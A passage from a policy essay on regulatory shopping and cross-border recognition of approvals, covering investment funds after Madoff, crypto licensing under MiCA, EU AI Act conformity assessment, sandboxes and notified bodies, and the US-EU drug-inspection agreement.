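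Countries differed on what a depositary owed when a fund's assets were lost. French courts ordered a depositary, RBC Dexia, to return assets that French funds had lost in the collapse of Lehman Brothers, although a Lehman company had been holding them. Luxembourg lawyers mostly thought the depositary owed a duty of supervision. A sponsor that chose Luxembourg was therefore also choosing how much its depositary would have to pay if assets were lost. In January 2009 Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, complained about these differences and asked the EU to tighten the rules.

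In February 2009, after Madoff's fraud came to light, Luxembourg's regulator, the CSSF, found that UBS's Luxembourg arm had seriously failed in its duty to supervise, and gave it three months to fix its procedures. UBS replied that wealthy clients had asked for the fund because they wanted to invest with Madoff. That may well be true of the first investors, but a fund with a retail passport is supposed to be safe for people who know nothing about how it began.

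Investors elsewhere could do little beforehand. In 2004, a fund had to notify each host country directly, and the host had two months to object to the fund's marketing plans, but no French official was responsible for asking who held the assets.

They could do little afterwards either. Some sued UBS in Luxembourg, where a court dismissed a set of test cases in March 2010. It held that the loss belonged to the fund, so only the fund's liquidators could claim for it. One investor appealed to Luxembourg's highest court and lost in 2015. The liquidators had meanwhile sued UBS and others for about €890 million. Although Luxembourg had approved the product, much of the compensation that reached people who had invested through feeders came from the United States, a much larger country with the power to collect it. By the end of 2024 a Justice Department fund had paid more than $4.3 billion to some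 41,000 of Madoff's victims in 127 countries, mostly with money that American prosecutors had recovered from people and banks connected with the fraud.

The EU tightened the depositary's duties in a 2014 directive, UCITS V, which took effect in March 2016. If shares or bonds in a depositary's custody disappear, it must now replace them or pay their value without undue delay, even if another firm was holding them. It avoids liability only if it proves that an external event caused the loss and that no reasonable effort could have prevented it. The depositary can't contract out of this duty, and investors can now rely on the duty directly. The detailed rules also close a gap specific to the Madoff fraud. When Herald, a Cayman fund, sued HSBC, a Luxembourg court had refused to order the return of securities. Under the new rules, a security counts as lost even if the fund's ownership of it "never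 existed".

Suppose a fund's statements show securities worth 100, but the real figure is zero. Before 2016, the fund had to prove that its depositary had been careless, and it might have recovered anything from 0 to 100 depending on the country. Now the depositary owes 100 unless it can prove a valid excuse. A depositary that could owe that much will check who really holds the assets, even if its supervisor is lax.

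This is one of the more encouraging episodes, because the EU removed a difference that sponsors could shop for and kept the passport. But the change took more than seven years and a large fraud that hurt well-connected people in France. Luxembourg itself suffered little. Its funds' assets fell from about €2.1 trillion at the end of 2007 to €1.6 trillion a year later, mostly because markets collapsed, and they were above their old level by the end of 2010. Luxalpha had held less than a tenth of a percent of the total. Concern for its reputation was evidently not enough to make Luxembourg check who was holding Luxalpha's money, and the scandal would have given it little reason to be more concerned afterward.

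### A passport for outsiders

The EU later created a second passport, for alternative funds, which are mostly hedge, private equity and property funds sold to professional investors. A 2011 directive gave the passport to managers and funds in the EU, and allowed the European Commission to extend it to other countries after advice from ESMA. Jersey, Guernsey and Cayman depend largely on such business, and the possible extension looked to them like an opportunity to sell throughout the EU from outside it.

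ESMA looked for significant obstacles in four areas: investor protection, competition, market disruption and the monitoring of risks to the financial system. Its first advice, in 2015, covered six places and gave unqualified approval to only three. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA approves extension of AIFMD passport*, people generally found that advice underwhelming. The Commission asked for more detail, particularly on how well foreign supervisors enforced their rules. In July 2016 ESMA (2016) gave its verdict on twelve countries and territories.

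| Country or territory | ESMA's advice in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Guernsey, Japan, Jersey, Switzerland | No significant obstacles |
| Hong Kong, Singapore | No significant obstacles for funds, but both made it easier for retail funds from only some EU states to sell there |
| Australia | No significant obstacles to competition, if it gave all EU states the relief that only some enjoyed |
| United States | Investor protection satisfactory, but possibly unequal access for funds offered to the public |
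| Bermuda, Cayman Islands | No definitive advice on investor protection and enforcement, because new rules were still unfinished |
| Isle of Man | Investor protection hard to assess without rules like the EU's |

Jersey and Guernsey did better than the United States, so ESMA didn't count small size against a jurisdiction. The obstacle for the United States was unequal market access, not safety. US managers might have found it easier to sell in Europe than European managers did in America, and the EU didn't want to grant that advantage without getting something in return. Anyone who hopes for recognition of AI assessments on purely technical grounds can expect similar bargaining.

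The Commission never activated the passport, even for the five jurisdictions that ESMA had cleared. The usual explanation is Brexit. The United Kingdom had voted to leave the EU less than four weeks before ESMA published its advice. London had Europe's largest fund management industry, and UK rules would be almost identical to the EU's on the day the country left. Granting Jersey a passport would have made it awkward to refuse one to Britain, and British managers would then have kept their access to the single market after Brexit. The Commission hasn't given this as its official reason, but the timing fits. When the EU revised the directive in 2024, it left the passport unused.

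Funds from these islands reach European investors through national private placement regimes instead. As ESMA explains, a fund from outside the EU must follow the rules of each country where it markets itself. The directive sets minimum requirements, including reports to the local authority and a cooperation agreement between supervisors. Since April 2026 it has also excluded funds from places on certain EU lists of tax and money-laundering risks. Each country can add conditions or close its market to these funds. Germany requires someone to perform the main duties of a depositary, while Italy does not offer this route.

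The islands have managed fairly well without a passport. The Commission reported in 2018 that only about 3% of alternative funds were on sale in more than three member states, compared with 37% of UCITS. A private equity fund with forty investors may need permission only in Germany and the Netherlands. Refusing to recognise a host is therefore much less drastic than a ban, since the importing country can still admit the product on its own terms. But Tern, the hypothetical AI company, would want a passport far more than the private equity fund does, because it puts one model online for everybody and would need permission almost everywhere at once.

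### Malta's quick licences

The EU has recently taken the same approach to crypto-assets. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a company that runs an exchange or holds customers' crypto needs a licence from one national authority. That licence lets it operate throughout the EU and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The licensing rules took effect on 30 December 2024, and Malta issued licences to two large exchanges, OKX and Crypto.com, on 27 January 2025.

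By July 2025 Malta had issued 5 of the 39 licences for service providers, behind Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. Malta has little more than 0.1% of the EU's people but had issued 13% of the licences. Its regulator, the MFSA, reasonably points out that Malta has had a similar national regime since 2018, so the regulator had years of experience when other authorities were just starting (MFSA, 2025).

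ESMA reviewed how Malta had licensed one company, which it did not name, and published the results on 10 July 2025. According to BusinessNow.mt, Malta fully met expectations for its staff and resources and largely met them for its supervision, but only partially met them for the authorisation itself. Several important matters were still unresolved when the company got its licence. According to CoinGeek, these included the company's plans for growth, its governance, possible conflicts of interest and some of its controls against money laundering.

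ESMA gave Malta a good grade for resources, although an official from another regulator had wondered before the review came out how such a small country could check so many companies so quickly. ESMA found that Malta had the experts but didn't give them enough time. According to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*, the reviewers couldn't understand why Malta hadn't used the authorisation process to make the company fix its main shortcomings first. A company has a strong incentive to do what a supervisor asks while it waits for permission to sell to some 450 million people. Once it has permission, the supervisor has to threaten to withdraw it, which is much harder to do to a large employer.

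ESMA examined only one file, so it didn't establish that Malta was laxer than other countries. A close look at a German or Dutch licence might have found similar gaps, and ESMA told all national authorities to learn from the review. The review also didn't find that customers had lost money. It does show that a competent authority can grant a licence too early, and an accreditor who checks an assessor's staff and equipment could easily miss this kind of mistake.

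### Complaints from Paris, Rome and Vienna

In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian authorities (AMF, FMA and Consob) asked for changes to the regulation. Their joint paper, *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, reports significant differences in how countries had applied it in the first few months. Ten platforms handle 90% of the world's crypto trading, and the largest were trying to serve all of Europe from one member state. The authorities accept that this is legitimate but fear it will make national supervisors compete with each other.

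Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who heads the French authority, was blunter. Crypto platforms were "doing their regulatory shopping all over Europe" in search of a weak link, she said, according to The Standard's *France threatens to block crypto licence passporting in EU regulatory fight*. She gave no examples of companies that had done this. She said France might refuse to accept another country's licence, a step she compared to an atomic weapon. France also has an interest in the matter, since companies can get their licences in Malta instead of Paris.

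The comparison with an atomic weapon is apt, because France would rather not use it. When Barbat-Layani repeated the threat in 2026, she added that carrying it out would be a "serious collective failure", PYMNTS reported. A host country that can only accept a licence or break the arrangement will accept many licences it has doubts about. It would be better off with milder powers, such as the right to limit a company's new customers while the problem is investigated.

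The joint paper also describes how a group can get around the rules even without a lax supervisor. The group sets up a licensed EU broker that passes customers' orders to the group's trading platform outside the EU. Customers see a European licence, but the group makes the important decisions abroad, where European authorities have no access to the trading data. The three authorities want brokers to use only platforms under MiCA or equivalent rules. When a company hands other essential tasks to a related firm abroad, they propose requiring either equivalent law and a cooperation agreement, or full supervision of the foreign firm by ESMA or the company's home authority.

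An AI company could easily build the same structure, with a licensed office in Europe that handles correspondence while the model, the engineers and the safety tests are elsewhere. Europeans would learn very little about the model from the office's licence.

### One supervisor for the biggest firms

The three authorities mainly asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies itself. During the negotiations over MiCA in 2022, the European Parliament had already "strongly insisted" on EU-level supervision of significant providers, according to a Council of the EU note from the time, but national governments kept that responsibility.

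The Commission tried again on 4 December 2025, with a large package of financial market reforms. According to another Council of the EU note, it proposed to put all crypto-asset service providers under ESMA. The European Central Bank supported this, but most governments preferred to hand over only the significant providers and disagreed about how to measure significance. Many favoured the number of active users, but governments were divided on whether to count the assets a company holds for its customers.

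On 9 October 2026 finance ministers agreed on the main points of their position. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) presents it as the centrepiece of a plan to deepen capital markets. Only the most significant cross-border crypto companies would move to ESMA supervision at first, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). A new executive board of a chair and five independent members would make decisions about them. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultancy's newsletter, puts the number of companies at ten to fifteen and complains that national authorities could still pause most of the board's decisions.

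Luxembourg had worried that its regulator would lose important powers to ESMA and that its financial centre would suffer. According to Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026), Luxembourg's finance minister called the package politically delicate for his country but accepted the compromise. A government that has built an industry on being the home supervisor will naturally resist giving up that role, and under these procedures it takes part in the EU's decision.

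Parliament's economic committee backed ESMA supervision of significant crypto companies by 38 votes to 8 in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text, so national authorities remain in charge for now. By the time of the vote, companies had been obtaining national licences for almost two years. The question of who should supervise them would have been simpler to settle in 2022, before any country had licence holders to protect.

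The same package would let a fund choose a depositary in another member state, which would reopen a question from the Madoff affair. Sponsors could then shop for the depositary separately from the domicile. Some governments have serious doubts about this, while others support it with safeguards. The committee's version would keep the depositary fully liable wherever it is, which should remove most of the temptation to pick a careless one.

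Governments have reasonable arguments for keeping supervision at home. National officials know their own companies, and a central authority's mistakes affect everyone. ESMA would also depend more on the companies it supervises, whose fees the Commission expects to rise from about 35% of ESMA's budget to 65%. But fees corrupt a supervisor mainly when the payer can switch to another one. Delaware could lose Meta to Texas, but a crypto company that wants European customers would have no supervisor other than ESMA to choose.

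The Commission itself enforces the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, so their developers gain little by shopping among member states for a supervisor. Crypto supervision may eventually be centralised in the same way. Malta's experience is a more useful guide for high-risk AI systems, for which national authorities are mostly responsible.

### Asking for the money back

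A UCITS investor who loses confidence in a fund, its manager or its home authority can ask for the money back. This gives the host a reason to be careful, because investors who leave take their fees with them. Withdrawals also helped to expose Madoff, whose clients asked for some $7 billion he didn't have during the crisis of late 2008. But the right to withdraw is of little use to investors who can't see that anything is wrong, and for years Madoff's statements had given his clients no reason to leave.

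Tern's customers can also leave, by cancelling their subscriptions. But if somebody uses Tern's model to attack a hospital, the patients have no subscriptions to cancel, so Tern's sales needn't fall. If the model is dangerous because it is unusually good at breaking into computers, it may even attract customers who want it for legitimate security work.

Fund investors also cannot lose more than they put in, so someone who puts €10,000 into a UCITS can lose at most €10,000. This limit makes the depositary's duty under UCITS V workable, because the depositary knows roughly what it may have to replace, and a large bank can afford to replace it. The damage from a frontier model is not limited by what its users paid. A private laboratory that wrongly passed Tern's model could owe far more than it owns, and money would not adequately replace some of what the victims had lost.

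## How are AI conformity assessments recognised across borders today?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements can be sold in every member state, much as an approved investment fund can. But the countries where these products are sold keep more power over AI systems than over funds. France's financial regulator must normally take a complaint about a Luxembourg fund to Luxembourg first, whereas French authorities can themselves investigate most high-risk AI systems sold in France.

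The arrangements for recognising AI conformity assessments across borders are only partly in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems and changed some of the rules on who checks those systems.

### One system's route to the market

Suppose Tern, the hypothetical AI company, sells call centres a system that judges from callers' voices whether they are distressed. Tern trained the system only for this task and didn't use its general-purpose model. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Tern's island address doesn't exempt it, because the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people inside the EU use their systems' output, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)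 explains.

Tern must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works, keep logs, and make sure people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Tern needs written procedures for meeting all these duties (a quality management system) and a representative in the EU.

Most of these requirements are broad. For example, the system might wrongly flag 4% of calm callers as distressed, but 9% of calm callers with a foreign accent. The Act requires Tern to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and check its data for bias, but it sets no numerical limit for either error rate.

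Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. A standard might require Tern to measure errors separately for each accent and to test a minimum number of callers. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, cites Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument that the real rule-making will take place in these standards. The standards are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the requirements.

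Article 43 of the Act determines who checks a system before it goes on sale.

| Tern's product | Who checks it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Tern | 2 December 2027 |
| Voice system that fully follows harmonised standards | Tern or a notified body, as Tern prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Voice system without such standards, or following only some of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
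| Software in a medical device that reads scans | Usually a notified body, under medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |

Of the uses on the Act's list, only biometric ones, such as the voice system, currently involve notified bodies. For hiring, education, credit and the other listed uses, providers assess their own systems. The Commission can extend outside checks to these uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the text of Article 43 on the legal site Springlex.

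For AI inside products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the assessment must also cover the AI. The Omnibus clarifies that a product doesn't need a notified body merely because it contains AI. If the product's law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, provided it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

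Tern can sometimes avoid the procedure by concluding that a system on the list isn't high-risk. This might work for software that only puts CVs into a common format, but never for software that profiles applicants. Tern must write down its reasons before it sells the system, and the national authorities can ask to see them. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept this registration requirement but reduced the information it calls for.

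### What the certificate does

A notified body that checks the voice system examines Tern's quality management and technical documentation. It can demand the training data, further tests and, if all other checks are insufficient, access to the trained model. A certificate lasts up to four years for a use on the Act's list and up to five for AI in a product, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

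Tern then signs a declaration that the system complies and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. If a notified body did the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Hiring software that Tern has assessed itself carries the mark without a number, so a buyer is relying on the seller's own claim that the software complies.

The mark lets Tern sell the voice system in all 27 member states, but national authorities can still act against it. If the French authority finds the system's 9% error rate unacceptable, it can order Tern to fix the problem, and can stop sales in France if Tern doesn't. It must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the French measure stands and the other states have to take similar steps. If one does object, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

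This gives France the intermediate power that its financial regulator lacks over crypto licences. A lax certificate from one country can still do harm, but it doesn't force the other 26 to accept the system. The safeguard only works if a French authority examines the system, which is hard when it may have thousands of self-assessed products to monitor.

### Too few assessors

In the EU, national authorities designate the notified bodies for AI. The Commission and the other member states can object before a body starts work, and the Commission can later investigate a body whose competence is in doubt.

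The Omnibus also added a list of codes for what each body is competent to check. To assess Tern's voice system, a body would need the code for emotion recognition, and probably also the one for systems that process signals and audio. At least on paper, a laboratory that specialises in lifts therefore can't claim to be qualified to assess voice systems.

Under *Article 35*, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the designated bodies. Few bodies are likely to have completed the designation process so far, because many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for creating the authorities that run it. By 17 June 2026 only nine member states had named both a notifying authority, which designates the assessors, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that follows the Act. Another 12 had legislation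 pending.

Germany has some of Europe's largest testing companies, but its upper house cleared the national law on AI supervision only in July 2026. The testing companies' association, TÜV-Verband, then called in *KI-MIG* for the notification process to start quickly. Notified bodies for medical devices had already warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI could "massively hinder" the Act, according to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025). These bodies have reasons to complain, since they would like more business and simpler paperwork, but the slow progress of governments supports their warning.

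Under the Omnibus, bodies that already check medical devices or lifts can also assess the AI inside them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an authority has confirmed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for their products take effect. New applicants can often use a single application for both the AI Act and the relevant product law.

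Tern's voice system has no such fallback, because no older product law covers it. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, Tern will need a notified body with the right codes and may face a long queue for one.

### Choosing a notified body

Where the Act requires a notified body, Tern can usually choose any in the EU with the right designation, and it pays the one it chooses. This is the clearest opportunity for jurisdiction shopping in the Act's product rules. The risk is smaller at first because assessors are scarce, and a body with plenty of work has little need to please its clients. The temptation to please them grows as more bodies enter the market and compete.

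Suppose each of three notified bodies has an independent 30% chance of passing a doubtful system. A company that can try each in turn, without the next one knowing about earlier rejections, has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting a certificate, compared with 30% if it can apply to only one, even though none of the three is corrupt or unusually lax.

The Act makes this harder by requiring applicants to declare that they haven't lodged the same application with another body, and by requiring a body that refuses a certificate to inform the others. Tern could still try again elsewhere, but the next assessor would know about the refusal. These rules do less to stop a company that learns from its competitors which body is easiest and applies there first.

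Notified bodies have failed badly in other industries, so the temptation is real. The EU has no comparable record for AI yet because the requirements that notified bodies will check don't apply until the end of 2027.

### Choosing a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under an authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. Britain's financial regulator opened one for financial technology in 2016, and regulators around the world copied it. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI, alone or jointly with other states. The Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also allowed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most general AI models, to run another at EU level.

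Ahern expects companies to shop among these sandboxes, which she calls sandbox arbitrage. Countries want a sandbox partly to attract AI businesses, and they have a lot of freedom in designing it. Some companies may prefer an authority known for being friendly to technology, or one that knows much less about the system than they do. She bases this on financial sandboxes and the uneven enforcement of EU data protection law, rather than on AI cases. Hardly any AI sandboxes were open when she wrote.

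A company seems to gain fairly little by finding a lenient sandbox. Participants must still obey other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer safety. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but people it harms can still sue. At the end it gets an exit report describing the tests and their results. Notified bodies and national authorities must take the report "positively into account", but it creates no presumption that the system complies.

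An exit report may be more useful to a company that assesses itself. If Tern takes the voice system to a notified body, an independent assessor will read a generous report with some scepticism. Tern assesses its hiring software itself, so it can show the report to buyers straight away, without an independent assessor reviewing it first. It can also show the report to any authority that later asks questions.

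The Act requires the Commission to ensure that countries recognise participation in each other's sandboxes, with the same legal effects throughout the EU. This is convenient for companies, but it also makes a lax sandbox more useful to them, because its reports will count for as much in Berlin as those of a strict one. Ahern therefore wants detailed common guidance, but she doesn't think the EU needs to replace the national sandboxes with a central one.

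Companies may also look for another jurisdiction for reasons other than leniency. Spain's sandbox received 44 applications in its first round and chose 12 projects, awarding a fifth of the marks for innovation or technical complexity. The other 32 applicants might look abroad because Spain had no room for them.

### Models that nobody certifies

No notified body certifies a general-purpose model. Providers have to document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The EU's AI Office supervises these duties. Providers can show that they meet them by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but this doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

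Central supervision prevents jurisdiction shopping among member states but makes the whole EU depend on one office. On 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

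The EU issues no certificate for AI models, so other countries have nothing to recognise. A government in Asia or Africa that wanted to rely on the EU's work couldn't conclude from a model being on sale in the EU that anyone in Europe had tested it and found it safe.

The Omnibus extended central supervision from models to many of the systems that companies build on them. If Tern rebuilds its voice system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office becomes the system's supervisor and takes responsibility for any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. Tern pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

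This arrangement looks better than the usual one because the company still pays the assessor but no longer hires it, so a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission. For now, it will apply to few systems, since national authorities will still oversee most AI in regulated products and biometrics is the only use on the Act's list that involves notified bodies.

Tern also has some choice under this arrangement. If an unrelated company builds the same voice system on Tern's model, a national authority supervises the system and the company picks its own notified body. Tern can't get this result by giving the work to a subsidiary, because the Omnibus treats companies in the same group as one. It could license the model to an independent partner, but it would then have to share the profits.

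### Assessors outside the EU

The laboratory in the mountain republic that tests Tern's models needs more than competence to issue certificates under the AI Act. *Article 39* sets two conditions for an assessor from outside the EU. Its country must have an agreement with the EU, and the assessor must meet the requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. These requirements include independence from the companies it checks. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 39*.

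Under Recital 127, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for recognising conformity assessments across borders and pursue mutual recognition agreements, as a way to honour the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. The recital doesn't oblige the Commission to reach an agreement with anyone.

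The EU has mutual recognition agreements with countries including the United States, Japan and Australia, which name the kinds of product they cover. They date from around the turn of the century, long before the EU wrote any requirements for AI. An agreement that lets a foreign laboratory certify a scanner's electrical safety doesn't also authorise it to assess the scanner's AI, because the AI Act's recital on mutual recognition calls for an agreement "to that extent", meaning one that covers assessments under the Act.

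Uuk reported in November 2026 that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Such a deal could help the republic's laboratory, but the parties would still have to agree on which assessors qualify, what they may certify and who checks their work.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may have their conformity assessments accepted in the EU by adopting the AI Act themselves. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) and adopt much of the EU's market law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act was still under scrutiny in June 2026 for inclusion in the EEA Agreement. If the three countries adopt it, they will apply the same rules as the member states, which is closer to harmonisation than to recognition of a foreign system.

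An assessor from outside the EU can also set up a company in a member state and apply for designation there. The British testing group BSI did this in the Netherlands for medical devices when the UK left the EU. This is expensive for a small laboratory, but it gives an EU authority a company to supervise.

Even a generous set of agreements would affect only the systems that need a notified body. Providers assess hiring software themselves, so the EU already accepts assessments of it made anywhere in the world. Tern can assess its own software on the island and sell it in Paris, while an independent and much stricter laboratory next door can't certify the voice system. The EU relies on its own authorities to catch false declarations after the sale, but the distinction is odd if the concern is foreign leniency.

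### Certificates for good management

Private certificates are already recognised across borders more easily than official ones. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard.

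Before a company receives such a certificate, a certification body audits it. An accreditation body confirms that the certification body is competent. Since July 2025, the standard ISO/IEC 42006 has set out what auditors of AI management need to know and how to calculate how long an audit should take. Accreditation bodies from many countries review each other and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equally reliable, under an arrangement that the International Accreditation Forum developed for management certificates in general.

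The arrangement helps a buyer in Brazil trust an auditor in Canada. But its members are accreditation bodies rather than governments, so it doesn't oblige any regulator to let a product into its market.

The certificate also does not mean that the company's model is safe. Suppose Tern's policy requires its chief executive to read the results of cyberattack tests before every release. The latest model gives usable help with 1 in 300 requests. The chief executive reads the results, considers them acceptable and releases the model. An auditor can certify that Tern identified the risk, tested for it and followed its procedure. The federation in the earlier example would still ban the model, because its limit is 1 in 1,000.

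A management certificate has some value, because a company with no procedure for reading its test results is probably more dangerous than one that has such a procedure. But it is a mistake for a customer or a minister to treat the certificate as a test of the product. European standards organisations have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management that the AI Act requires, because the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives organisations a lot of freedom to set their own objectives.

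Testing companies are also developing their own certificates. In November 2026 Germany's TÜV organisations moved their first joint AI certification programme from a pilot into regular operation, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Customers may value its certificates, but a voluntary certificate can't replace one from a notified body where the Act requires it.

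### Singapore's translation tables

The 2023 mapping between Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and the US institute NIST's framework is a more modest tool, a table that matches the questions in the toolkit with parts of the framework. Singapore later produced a similar table for ISO/IEC 42001.

Suppose Tern has already collected evidence for AI Verify that a person can overrule its hiring software. The table shows where NIST's framework covers human oversight, so Tern can reuse that evidence there.

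The mapping tables are not certifications, and neither government promises to accept the other's conclusions. Two frameworks can share a requirement but differ on what evidence meets it. One assessor might accept that a manager can overrule the software, while another wants proof that managers sometimes do. Still, mapping is a sensible preparation for mutual recognition because it shows where two countries' requirements differ in substance before anyone has to negotiate over them.

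### Britain borrows the CE mark

The UK goes much further with medical devices. Hospitals in Great Britain can buy devices that carry the EU's CE mark without a second British assessment. Some of these devices use AI, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. The manufacturer has to register with the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which can still act against an unsafe device.

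Britain accepts the EU's CE mark on medical devices unilaterally, even though the EU stopped accepting certificates from British notified bodies at the start of 2021. This arrangement is closer to equivalence than to mutual recognition, because a British government can end it at any time. Regulations from 2023 set acceptance to end in 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law the device met, but the MHRA has since proposed to accept the mark indefinitely.

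A CE mark on a device that reads brain scans is much more useful than a management certificate because it concerns the product itself and means that the manufacturer has produced clinical evidence for the device's intended use. For many kinds of medical software, it also reflects a stricter check than British rules require. British law still follows older EU directives that let manufacturers certify a lot of software themselves, whereas newer EU law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software.

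The CE mark on a medical device doesn't yet show that its AI meets the EU's AI Act, because the Act's requirements for medical devices don't start until August 2028. If Britain still accepts CE-marked devices then, British patients could benefit from the Act's checks without Parliament having passed an AI law.

They would be equally exposed if the EU relaxed its rules. In December 2026 the TÜV-Verband warned that a pending reform of EU medical-device law could create new risks for patients by reducing independent checks and allowing exemptions from the AI Act. Its members earn money from those checks, so it has a financial interest in keeping them. But if the reform passes, British hospitals could receive devices that met a lower standard without the British government having decided to lower it. The government could refuse to accept the CE mark, but it would then need enough British assessors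 to check the devices again, or patients would have to go without them.

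## What happened when other industries relied on foreign inspectors?

The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but didn't fully do so until 2019. Both had strict regulators, and neither was trying to attract drug companies by being lax, so relying on foreign inspectors is evidently difficult even without a race to the bottom.

### Six annexes

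The 1998 agreement had a general framework and an annex for each of six sectors. Each side chose its own testing laboratories and vouched for their competence, though the other side could challenge those choices.

Telecoms equipment was the easiest sector. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that its makers increasingly followed international standards, so laboratories on both sides already tested for much the same things. The annexes for telecoms and for electromagnetic interference came into operation in December 2000 and were still working in 2016. An annex for pleasure boats lasted only until 2006, when the EU added noise and emissions rules that the annex didn't cover.

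The annex on electrical safety never took effect. It required the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, to rely on European authorities to visit and vouch for European laboratories. Applications arrived from 15 member states, mostly in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several as incomplete, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and began to charge fees. The European Commission thought this violated the agreement. American manufacturers had little reason to help, because they could already sell most electrical goods in Europe on their own declaration of conformity, and OSHA's procedures protected them from European competitors in the US.

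Trade negotiators had grouped the six sectors together partly so that exporters on each side would gain about equally. But the agreement gave regulators extra work without enough money to do it. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes". The medical-device annex was defunct by 2003.

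In 2004 the Commission concluded that it wasn't worth negotiating more such agreements between countries whose rules differed. That year the EU and the United States easily reached a separate agreement on 49 types of marine equipment. Both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, so each could accept the other's certificates without worrying about a lower standard.

### The drug factories

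The annex on medicines covered factory inspections, not decisions about whether a drug works. According to *USA and EU adopt Mutual Recognition Agreement*, it stalled because the FDA doubted that all of Europe's national inspectorates were equally good, while the EU insisted that the agreement cover all its members. The FDA therefore had to accept every inspectorate, including the weakest, or none.

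A 2012 US law gave the FDA clear authority to recognise foreign inspections. From 2014 the FDA and European regulators cooperated more closely, and the FDA began sending observers when European inspectorates audited each other. BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other's GMP Inspections* reported that the FDA had observed 14 of these audits by March 2017, including one of Sweden's inspectorate by Norway and the United Kingdom.

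The two sides then replaced the old annex with one that let the FDA approve each member state individually, as it wanted, and set a deadline of July 2019 for finishing. The FDA accepted eight countries in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. From that day, European importers could stop retesting each batch of American medicine, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

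The agreement has saved the FDA a lot of work. *Drug Safety* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that European inspection reports replaced about 100 FDA inspections in the 2019 fiscal year and almost 200 in 2023. The FDA carried out 621 foreign inspections in 2023, so without the European reports it would have needed to do nearly a third more, while losing experienced inspectors faster than it could replace them.

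The FDA can still inspect a European factory whenever it wants, for example after a tip from an informant. It has no comparable agreement with China or India, which have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the United States, because it has doubts about their capacity to oversee their own manufacturers. By relying on strict foreign regulators, the FDA can spend more of its inspectors' time in countries whose regulators it trusts less.

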